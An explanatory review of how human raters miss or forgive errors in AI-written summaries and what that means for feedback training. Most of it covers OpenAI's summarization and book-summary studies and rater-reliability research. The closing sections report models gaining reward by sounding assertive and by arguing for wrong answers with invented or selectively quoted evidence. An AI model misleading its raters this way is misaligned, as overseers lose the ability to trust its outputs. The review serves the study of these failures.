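The wording of the accuracy question also doesn't clearly separate faithfulness from coverage. A summary that leaves out half the post doesn't contain the same information as the post, so a rater could reasonably treat an omission as an accuracy problem. The printed 2020 instructions put less emphasis on unsupported content than the 2019 ones, which listed it as the only fault for Reddit posts. Raters may have learned a stricter standard in practice, because they also received a worked example and regular feedback,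 and the paper prints only an excerpt of the instructions.

The scoring rubric was much more specific. A summary with anything unsupported or contradictory, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. One substantial error meant a 4, and a summary that was completely wrong or made up got a 1. An accurate summary also could not mix up people or be misleading. The reward model learned only from the comparisons, so these scores were not part of the training signal. Under the training instructions, a summary with a small made-up detail could still be the right choice if it captured the post better.

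Later work reused the scoring definitions in training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for generating reward labels for summaries with a language model. The prompt repeats the 2020 definition of accuracy almost word for word but leaves out the cap of 5.

### A split vote over a wedding dress

One comparison in the paper shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for dresses on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry about it while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together.

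Raters had two summaries to choose from:

- Summary A has the poster "having doubts about whether or not to try on wedding dresses" and also doubting her bridal party's ability to get things done.
- Summary B has her expecting to "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

Stiennon and colleagues considered A inaccurate because the poster never explicitly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B entirely accurate but said it missed the general essence of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

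The four who chose A may have missed the error, thought "doubts" was a fair description of the poster's anxiety, or noticed the problem but preferred the summary that covered both of her worries. The last explanation would fit the instructions, which put essence first and accuracy third, but the paper doesn't give their reasons. B is also imperfect by the strict rubric, since the poster is afraid that she might cry and B says she predicts it.

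If a reward model learned from these seven votes alone, its loss would be smallest with A scoring 0.29 higher than B. With one vote per comparison, which was the usual arrangement, the recorded preference would favor the inaccurate summary four times in seven. This example doesn't show how common such conflicts were, because the researchers picked it from ten contested comparisons to illustrate the trade-off. (The paper's text attributes both summaries to the larger feedback-trained model, while the caption describes them as coming from supervised baselines.)

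The paper also prints a randomly chosen comparison between two summaries by the larger feedback-trained model. The post is from a dog owner who has tried many flea treatments and writes that only one, Comfortis, has worked. Summary A lists Comfortis among the products to which fleas are becoming resistant, which contradicts the post. Summary B opens with "Nothing has worked on our fleas", which the poster writes at first but then qualifies. The researchers don't comment on either statement. Even a rater who noticed both problems had to pick one of the summaries. The model must have chosen words with some randomness to produce two different summaries. In the final tests it always used the most probable next word, so its output there may have been more accurate.

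### How the finished models scored

Raters preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the larger feedback-trained model, OpenAI reports 70%, or 65% after adjusting for length. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction, also found large gains from feedback training that grew with model size, though it used GPT-3.5 rather than human raters to judge overall preference.

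Raters also scored individual summaries on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues report that the feedback-trained models beat the supervised baselines on all four, with the clearest gain in coverage. They don't state the size of the accuracy gain in the text. Summaries from the larger feedback-trained model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

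Models that scored higher on coverage also tended to score higher overall. One example is the ratings for a post in which an 18-year-old asks how to interpret a new relationship.

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| The post's title | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| The post's first two sentences | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.7B supervised baseline | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.3B feedback-trained model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
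| 6.7B feedback-trained model | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The supervised baseline's summary essentially repeated the title. It was accurate but not very useful, and the rater scored it far below a reference summary that contained at least one substantial error.

The paper's appendix prints 37 ratings like these, covering three posts and two news articles. In that small sample, the overall score has a correlation of 0.93 with coverage and 0.23 with accuracy. Leaving out copied titles and openings, which always scored 7 for accuracy, changes the correlations to 0.92 and 0.38. Part of the difference arises because 30 of the 37 summaries scored the maximum of 7 for accuracy, so accuracy varied too little to explain much of the variation in overall scores. Accuracy may also have improved less than coverage because it had less room to rise.

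Length contributed to the gain in coverage. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI found that its models came to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about a third of the preference gap between the larger feedback-trained model and its supervised baseline. The extra length makes the accuracy gain more impressive, since longer summaries tend to contain more errors.

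In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an entailment classifier on OpenAI's released summaries. It classified 94.6% of the larger feedback-trained model's TL;DR summaries as supported by the source, compared with 94.1% for their own supervised model. On news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarize, the supervised model scored higher, at 92.5% compared with 91.5%. The supervised model was a version of T5, which differs from OpenAI's baseline in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. OpenAI's TL;DR summaries were also longer, averaging 37 tokens compared with 28 for T5. If errors occur at a constant rate per token, OpenAI's model made about 30% fewer errors per token.

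OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for the smaller feedback-trained model gives the most concrete figure for remaining errors. Raters gave 7% of the model's summaries an accuracy score of 4 or less, which under the rubric means at least one substantial error. The 7% excludes summaries with only minor unsupported details, which would have scored 5.

All of these human scores probably came from raters whose comparisons had also helped train the models, since the paper describes a single pool of raters and doesn't mention a separate group for evaluation. If those raters tended to overlook some kind of error, the reward model would not have learned to penalize it, and the accuracy scores would not reveal it either.

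### Less copying at the larger size

The accuracy gains of 2019 came mostly from copying whole sentences, so it matters how much the 2020 models copied. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying using bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. They took the longest sequence of bigrams that appears in the same order in both the summary and the source, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary.

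| Model | TL;DR, 1.3B | TL;DR, 6.7B | CNN/Daily Mail, 1.3B | CNN/Daily Mail, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on TL;DR | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Feedback-trained on TL;DR | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

On both datasets, feedback made the smaller model copy more and the larger model copy less. Extra copying could explain some of the smaller model's improvement in accuracy, but not the larger model's, since its overlap with the source fell by 2.9 points on TL;DR while its accuracy rose. This is a favorable result by the standard that Ladhak and colleagues later proposed, which is whether a system is more faithful than its level of copying would predict. Invented phrases would also lower the overlap, but the raters' accuracy scores suggest they are unlikely to explain the drop.

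The new rating process may not be the main reason that the models copied so little. They started from a supervised baseline, and the 2019 models that started from one had also copied far less than those trained on feedback alone. The 2020 project also used larger models, filtered the dataset and changed the training algorithm. No experiment varied only the rating process, so its contribution to accuracy is unknown.

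### Errors that raters caught and errors they let pass

Raters who used the strict rubric noticed unsupported details, including plausible ones. One CNN/Daily Mail reference summary in the released data places Newcastle United 13th in the league. The article reports that the club is nine points clear of relegation but doesn't give its position. The rater wrote "13th??" and scored the summary 5 for accuracy, as the rubric required for a small addition.

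This fits the researchers' review of the 20 news references that raters had marked down most heavily against copied opening sentences. Half of these references added information missing from the article. Journalists had written these details as highlights for the same web page, but the raters had no way of knowing this and marked the summaries down because the details looked invented. Without the 20 summaries, the references would have gained about half a point relative to the copied openings.

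A rater also caught an error in the smaller feedback-trained model's summary of an article about an airline removing a crying toddler from a flight. The summary ended with the claim that the incident "was later determined to have been justified." The paper prints only part of the article, but two other summaries, both scored 7 for accuracy, attribute this view to the airline. The model apparently presented the airline's defense of its staff as an independent finding. The rater gave the summary 4 for accuracy and 3 overall.

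The larger model's summary of the relationship post contains an error that seems to have gone unnoticed. The poster wants to know whether he needs to ask if they are boyfriend and girlfriend, or whether going out several times implies it. He also wants to know whether he should ask if she likes him the way he likes her. The summary joins the second question to the end of the first, so that he wonders whether going out several times implies that she likes him, which he doesn't ask in the post. The rater gave the summary 7 on every measure.

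A milder case is the smaller model's summary of a post about a boyfriend who plays a video game for at least two hours a day, and all day on weekends when he can. The summary says he plays "all day", and it also scored 7 for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues don't call either summary wrong, and another reader might accept both as loose paraphrases. But both scores look generous under a rule that caps accuracy at 5 for any contradiction, however small.

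If raters often missed errors like these, the 7% figure for substantial errors is too low. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that an inaccurate news summary is easy to notice, because one only has to read the article. That is true of Newcastle's league position, which a reader can see is missing from the article. The merged question is harder to spot because both halves appear in the post, and a rater has to remember what each half went with.

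## Which errors raters notice and how much they count

Raters accept summaries that contain errors even when the source is short enough for them to check every claim. More careful checkers find mistakes in summaries that raters accepted, and in one dataset they found mistakes in a quarter of them. The evidence that raters miss errors is much stronger than the evidence that they notice errors and forgive them, partly because few studies have tested the second possibility directly.

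### Three reasons an error can survive

Suppose an article says the council voted to close the pool, but a rater prefers a summary that says it voted to close the library. The rater may not have checked for errors and chosen the summary for its style or length. The rater may have checked but missed this error, since the article mentions both buildings. Or the rater may have noticed it but given it little weight because the other summary seemed worse in other ways.

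The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Three follow-up steps would separate them:

| What happened | Asked to check each sentence | Shown the error | Asked to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Finds the error | Had not noticed it | May switch |
| Overlooked it | Probably misses it again | Had not noticed it | May switch |
| Discounted it | Finds the error | Had already noticed it | Keeps the same choice |

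The last step matters because a rater who didn't check for an error might not have cared about it anyway. Some raters will also dispute that the statement is an error. Most studies cover only one step, in which someone rechecks the summaries more carefully and counts the errors that earlier raters let through. That count doesn't show whether the raters would have chosen differently had they known about the errors.

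### How much an error lowers the overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how strongly different kinds of error affect people's overall opinion of a model's output. The tasks were summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions from Amazon specifications, and answering how-to questions. The 900 outputs came from four language models (Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) and from the human-written references for each task.

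One group of crowd raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error. One of these, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request. In summarization, the request contains the article, so inconsistency is a failure of faithfulness. "Factuality" meant being wrong about the world, regardless of what the request said.

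The researchers then used regression to predict the first group's scores from the second group's error labels. Hosking and colleagues give these estimates of how much each error lowers the score:

| Error | Points lost on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
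| Inconsistency with the request | 0.21 |

The other four kinds of error, including self-contradiction, had an estimated effect of zero. Of the six that lowered scores, inconsistency had the smallest effect, but its 0.21 points are not negligible, since the average scores of the best and worst systems were only 0.30 apart.

The true penalty for inconsistency is probably larger. The researchers used the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks every weight toward zero, especially the weights for rare errors. In the method's usual software form, their setting would take about 0.2 points off the weight for inconsistency, which raters marked in about 6% of outputs, and about 0.5 points off the weight for refusals, which were rarer. Without this shrinkage, inconsistency might lower ratings by about 0.4 points, which would still be the smallest penalty of the six. For the same reason, the zero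 weight for self-contradiction is weak evidence that it doesn't affect ratings. Raters marked it in under 2% of outputs, and the method could shrink a real penalty of 0.6 points to zero.

The error labels also overlap. When the researchers left irrelevance out of the regression, the weight for inconsistency rose from 0.21 to 0.48, presumably because raters often gave the same output both labels.

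It is hard to say how much of this applies to summaries, because the published results pool the three tasks and the weight for inconsistency is based on only about 50 outputs. Most of those outputs are probably summaries and product descriptions, since a how-to question contains little information to misrepresent.

The low weight could mean that raters noticed most inconsistencies and deducted little for them, or that they noticed few and deducted a lot. Their pay suggests that many didn't check for inconsistencies. Raters earned 30 pence for scoring a pair of outputs, and the median rate was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 85 seconds. That is hardly enough time to check two summaries against a news article, though it is plenty for scoring two answers to a one-line question.

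### Confident wording hides errors

Crowd raters also missed many errors when Hosking and colleagues asked about them directly. In a second experiment, they generated 1,500 outputs for the same three tasks, with Llama 2 13B replacing the human references. They instructed the models to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and the raters couldn't see these instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves. Hosking (2024) writes in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that they took the time to check each one carefully because they had a vested interest in the study.

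The table shows how many outputs each group marked as inconsistent with the request, leaving out refusals.

| Style requested | Crowd raters | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Complex | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

Crowd raters reported a third as many inconsistent outputs as the researchers did when the model had no style instruction, and about a seventh as many when it wrote assertively. The ratio was almost the same for simple and complex wording. Factual errors followed a similar pattern, with the crowd's rate falling from 7.1% for cautious outputs to 2.2% for assertive ones, while the researchers' rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%.

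The researchers' percentages for inconsistency correspond to only 6 to 11 outputs in each style, so the rise from 14.6% to 19.3% could be chance. The crowd's fall from 8.5% to 2.6% is less likely to be chance, because the crowd rates seem to cover all the outputs, not just the 300. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the voting rule. The researchers collected about four judgments per output and used the most common answer, so an error that only one rater caught did not count.

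Raters reported more errors in cautious outputs, but some of these may be false alarms. As a quality control in the first experiment, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither depends on the request. People who dislike a response seem to expect errors in it, and cautious outputs received the lowest quality scores.

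Assertive wording is a problem for feedback training because raters like it. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with their overall quality scores. A model could therefore gain reward by learning to sound more certain, which would also make its errors harder for raters to see. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the models' training differed in other ways.

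### Crowd raters and more careful raters

OpenAI's 2020 raters had far more training than Hosking's, and the choice of rater makes a large difference. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked three groups of raters whether the same 96 summaries were consistent with their sources. Language models had written the summaries, and the sources were short stories from Reddit averaging 767 words.

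Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers from Upwork, one of the platforms where OpenAI had recruited, judged 64% faithful, and the researchers judged 45% faithful. If the researchers were right, the Mechanical Turk workers accepted at least 95% of the unfaithful summaries and the Upwork freelancers accepted at least 35%. *LongEval* (2023) found a similar gap on longer sources. In its test with errors planted by researchers, Mechanical Turk workers were 62% accurate and Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were 90% accurate.

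Agreement among raters is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *SummEval* (2020), crowd workers at first agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did (0.49 against 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, but the crowd's average scores barely correlated with the experts'. In one example, errors in a summary lowered the experts' scores for consistency, coherence and relevance but not the crowd's. In another, crowd workers mistook bad grammar for a factual problem.

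*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that crowdsourced labels were too unreliable, so the researchers did the labeling themselves. It cites earlier work by Falke and colleagues in which agreement reached 0.75 only with 12 judgments per example. The 2020 OpenAI project usually collected one judgment per comparison.

Raters agree more on some kinds of error than on others. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) introduced DeFacto, a dataset for which Mechanical Turk workers looked for factual errors, classified them and wrote corrections. On 100 summaries with three sets of labels each, agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary had unsupported content and only 0.19 on whether it had a contradiction. Some of that difference may come from workers classifying the same error differently. But the difference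 fits the 2020 examples of Newcastle's league position, which a rater caught, and the merged question, which a rater missed.

### Scores that barely depend on the source

A rater who doesn't check the source must be judging the summary on something else. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, using 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and summaries by 12 systems. Under one procedure, raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5 without seeing the article. Under another, raters from the same pool had the article and scored how well each summary covered the article's important information.

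Across the 12 systems, average scores given with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. Both sets of scores also correlated with length, at 0.88 with the article and 0.83 without it. Holding length constant still leaves a correlation of about 0.74 between the two sets, so length doesn't explain all of the agreement, though 12 systems are too few for a precise figure.

A rater's general taste also predicted their scores with the article better than other readers' scores did. Liu and colleagues looked at four people who had each rated about 20 examples both with and without the article. Their scores with the article had an average correlation of 0.40 with their own scores without it, and only 0.19 with the average of other people's scores with the article.

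Raters scored GPT-3's summaries highest both with the article (3.76) and without it (3.72), and scored the reference summaries lowest (2.94 and 2.85). Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human preferences may learn tastes like these, which have little to do with the source.

The question was about coverage, so these results don't directly show that raters ignored errors. Longer summaries usually do cover more, so a rater could make a reasonable guess from length without the article, but the scores would have been much the same if nobody had read the articles.

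### Whether narrower questions expose hidden errors

One remedy is to replace the overall question with smaller ones. Liu and colleagues broke reference summaries into single facts and had Mechanical Turk workers check whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Agreement was 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for overall scores. This shows that ordinary raters can answer small questions consistently. But the method could not have exposed unsupported content, because the facts came from the references and workers were never asked about details a system had invented.

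Asking raters only about accuracy helps less when they still judge whole summaries. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge four systems' summaries only on factual consistency. On CNN/Daily Mail, agreement was 0.04 when workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, 0.16 when they picked the most and least consistent of the four, and 0.29 when they also said how large the difference was. On XSum, where the systems differed more, the three figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.31. When workers repeated their 1-to-5 ratings a week later, the ratings changed by 0.92 points on average. Choosing between summaries is therefore at least as reliable as rating them one by one, which gives some support for training on comparisons. Tang and colleagues measured reliability and did not look for errors that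 raters had missed.

Labeling each sentence can reveal errors that are missed when the whole summary gets a single label, though the results vary widely between datasets. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, all five language models flagged at least one sentence in 2% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful in the CNN/Daily Mail part of one benchmark, and in 40% of those in the rest of it. The figures for the other two benchmarks were 7% and 14%. A person reviewed samples of the flagged sentences and confirmed between 50% and 89% of them as errors, depending on the benchmark. Some sentences that people had labeled faithful also contained a smaller claim that the source didn't support.

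Subbiah and colleagues' results are less encouraging. After the overall question, they had three Upwork freelancers label every sentence and explain each error. Agreement was very high, at 0.85, but the freelancers still found 63.5% of the summaries faithful. The overall question had given almost the same figure, 64%, under slightly different voting rules. The researchers had answered only the overall question and found many more problems, so their care and experience probably mattered more than whether raters judged whole summaries or single sentences.

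In one of the stories, the narrator invites a woman to be his valentine and then kills her for her heart, but the summary describes a protagonist "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The sentence-by-sentence check missed this error, which is obvious once somebody points it out. Even the researchers missed errors. The three of them initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and after settling their differences, they still accepted about half of the summaries in which only two of the three freelancers had caught errors.

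Such errors were more common in newer models' summaries. All three freelancers caught the same error in 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by the older models, but in only 5 of the 20 by the newer models.

The clearest evidence that raters miss errors even when looking for them comes from a second check of DeFacto, a dataset whose workers had passed a qualification test and had the job of finding errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a language model list possible errors in each summary, then checked every item themselves. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto's workers had labeled consistent, 128 contained errors and another 88 were too unclear to label. Across the whole dataset, the number of known errors rose by 31%.

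Narrow questions can also lead raters to report errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked the exact words that were wrong in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as unsupported. The procedure may have exposed some hidden errors, but the many false reports made them hard to pick out.

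Raters can do better on news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two people labeled 269 sentences from news summaries as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, and they agreed on 87% of them. People can therefore apply sentence labels fairly consistently, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the errors they would have missed when comparing summaries as a whole.

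### When preferring the flawed summary is reasonable

Raters who pick the less accurate summary may still be choosing well if it covers more of the important points, as the majority arguably did in the wedding-dress comparison.

Many errors are also small. One error in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' dataset is a footballer's first name that the article doesn't give. Hosking and colleagues' raters answered only yes or no for each kind of error, so a slip like that counted the same as a reversed verdict. If most of the inconsistencies they marked were minor, sensible raters would lower the overall score only a little for them on average. It is fair for a refusal to write a summary to lower the score more than a wrong name does.

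Experts also have trouble classifying borderline cases. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues measured agreement of 0.75 when they counted only clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, but 0.58 when they included the borderline cases. A rule that any unsupported detail makes a summary unfaithful would settle these cases, but not necessarily in the way readers want.

This defense applies only to errors that the rater knew about. A rater who didn't realize that the valentine story ends in murder didn't choose to give up accuracy for some other quality. If low weights on errors reflect a considered judgment, they should stay low when people check for errors before giving their overall opinion.

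Hosking and colleagues asked some raters to check outputs for errors before giving an overall score, and asked others only for the score. The scores from raters who had checked for errors correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error. Raters who hadn't checked slightly preferred Falcon to MPT (3.79 against 3.76), while those who had checked preferred MPT (3.77 against 3.66). Raters marked inconsistencies more than twice as often in Falcon's outputs as in MPT's (8.1% against 3.1%).

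This suggests that at least some of the errors would have counted more if raters had looked for them. But with 180 outputs per model, the swing could be due to chance. The higher correlations are also weak evidence, because the same people supplied both the error labels and the second set of scores. Someone who disliked an output might mark more errors in it and also score it lower. A cleaner test would have one group mark the errors and show those marks to a second group before they choose.

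## When the source is too long to check

A rater who doubts a detail in the summary of a Reddit post can reread the whole post in under two minutes. With a novel, a rater may need only one passage to confirm a true statement, but can need to know the entire book to rule out an invented one. Even in documents of ordinary length, finding the relevant evidence is the slowest part of checking a summary, according to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025). When the source is a book, people who train a summarizer on comparisons have to either give raters something shorter to check or accept judgments from raters who haven't read the whole book.

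### Training on books that raters had not read

OpenAI took the first approach. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, most of them novels. Their raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The researchers therefore split each book into short passages and had the model summarize each one, then summarize the summaries until only one was left.

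| Level | What the model summarizes | Maximum summary length | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| Second | 10 to 13 summaries from the lowest level | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher levels, usually two | Usually up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few |

The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide some context from earlier in the story.

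Training followed the 2020 method of imitation, comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The instructions were clearer about faithfulness than in 2020, when the question about accuracy could also be read as a question about coverage. Accuracy now meant that everything in the summary "should faithfully reflect the original passage", and it was the second of three main criteria, after coverage. Raters also judged how well each summary used its length, so that longer summaries had no automatic advantage.

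At the lowest level, checking was about as easy as it had been with Reddit posts. Raters spent an estimated 2.5 minutes reading a passage and 1.5 minutes on each comparison, and they usually made three comparisons per passage. At higher levels, however, they checked each summary against a series of earlier summaries by the model. Wu and colleagues told raters to compare a summary only with this direct input, not with the part of the book it covered. Under this rule, a summary that repeated a false statement from its input was faithful.

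The model summarized an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. It saw only a passage in which somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this meant a dance. A careful rater with the same passage would have had little reason to object. The proposal would then be part of the input at the next level of summarization, where a rater could mark down a summary for leaving out such an important event.

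Errors also build up from level to level. Suppose each round of summarizing keeps a statement accurate 95% of the time. After four rounds, the statement has an 81% chance of still being accurate, and a final summary with ten such statements has only a 13% chance of being free of errors (if errors are independent). A rater at any one level would still see summaries that were 95% accurate. The reinforcement learning didn't correct for this because it rewarded each summary separately, so it penalized a mistake that ruined the final summary no more than one that disappeared at the next level.

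Wu and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They would have liked raters to consult the book when the summaries they were given were confusing or contradictory, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and allowing this would have complicated both the software and the raters' task.

### How readers of the books scored the summaries

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site for book reviews. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

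The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, so roughly four in five scored 4 or less. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. Feedback-trained models of this size scored significantly higher overall than the supervised baseline of the same size. But whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors.

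These are scores for overall quality, which also reflect coverage and coherence. The paper prints separate accuracy scores for a few books, including these two:

| Book | Summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | Best human-written | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| | Feedback-trained model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | Supervised baseline | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | Best human-written | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
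| | Feedback-trained model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| | Supervised baseline | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The researchers picked these two books because a feedback-trained summary had scored 2 overall for one and 3 for the other, so the table can't show whether feedback usually raised accuracy, but it does show how bad the errors could be. *In an Instant* is about a girl called Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. In the feedback-trained model's summary, Mo dies in the crash but later attends a wedding, and Finn's brother Oz also becomes the brother of another character, Vance. The summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* gives the main character a brother called Buzz who dies of an overdose soon after the family emigrates, and then describes the overdose of her actual brother, Nana.

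The raters' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters. It sometimes called the protagonist by the name of a minor character, or even of the author. It also added things it had learned elsewhere. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still wrote "Voldemort".

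The limits on what raters could check don't explain all of these errors. The model couldn't see the whole book either, and it would have misread the request for a hand no matter how good its raters were. Feedback at the higher levels also did little. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as models trained at every level. This may be because raters agreed less with each other when working from less coherent summaries. Raters couldn't look at the book during training in any version of the experiment, so we don't know how many errors access to it would have prevented.

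### Help from model-written critiques

Another way to make checking easier is to point out possible errors to the rater. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) on topic-based summarization, where each summary covers one aspect of a text. In one example, the task was to summarize the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's answer was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

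The experiment used stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, which take very roughly 6 to 12 minutes to read. Raters had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. They had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to spend long enough to find all the flaws at least 90% of the time. They needed to read only as much of the text as this required. Half of the raters also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

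Raters who were shown critiques listed about 50% more flaws than raters who weren't, and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average quality score was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Some of the additional flaws could have been false alarms that raters accepted because a model had suggested them. To test for this, the researchers had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and record what it was. The writers later checked whether other raters had found it.

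| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' criticisms that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 4 to 32 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but false alarms don't seem to explain the improvement, because the share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed.

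Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Without critiques, they caught 27%, although they had the source and as much time as they wanted. They seem to have missed flaws more because they overlooked them than because they couldn't check for them. Some raters may also have skipped the part of the text that exposed the flaw, since they didn't have to read everything. The writers had tried to hide these flaws, so raters probably catch ordinary ones more than 27% of the time.

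The critiques helped more with coverage than with accuracy. Most pointed out something missing from the summary, and raters' reports of coverage problems rose most, while their reports of inaccuracies rose only modestly. If raters used such critiques while making training comparisons, they might weigh omissions even more heavily than they already do. Saunders and colleagues didn't test that. They first tried helping raters with comparisons but found that setup harder to work with, and they didn't train a summarizer on the assisted judgments.

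### Raters with three minutes and a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied raters who had the source but too little time to read it. The long-passage task was question answering, not summarization. A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps 16 minutes to read.

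The 35 raters were experienced readers hired through Upwork, who earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They judged a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses.

| Reward model learned from | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
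|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |

The model's correctness barely changed, so the higher approval didn't come from better answers. Easier questions can't explain the increase in the rates for wrong answers, because those rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes in both cases.

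The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and supported by more convincing evidence, some of it invented and some quoted selectively from the passage. A selective quotation is especially hard to catch in three minutes, because the rater finds the words in the passage but has no time to read the text around them. A summary could mislead in the same way by stating a character's lie as fact. One problem Wu's raters reported was a quotation that misrepresented a character, such as one who was pretending to be somebody else.

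A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this effect ordinary feedback training would produce. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. A model trained this way can improve its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

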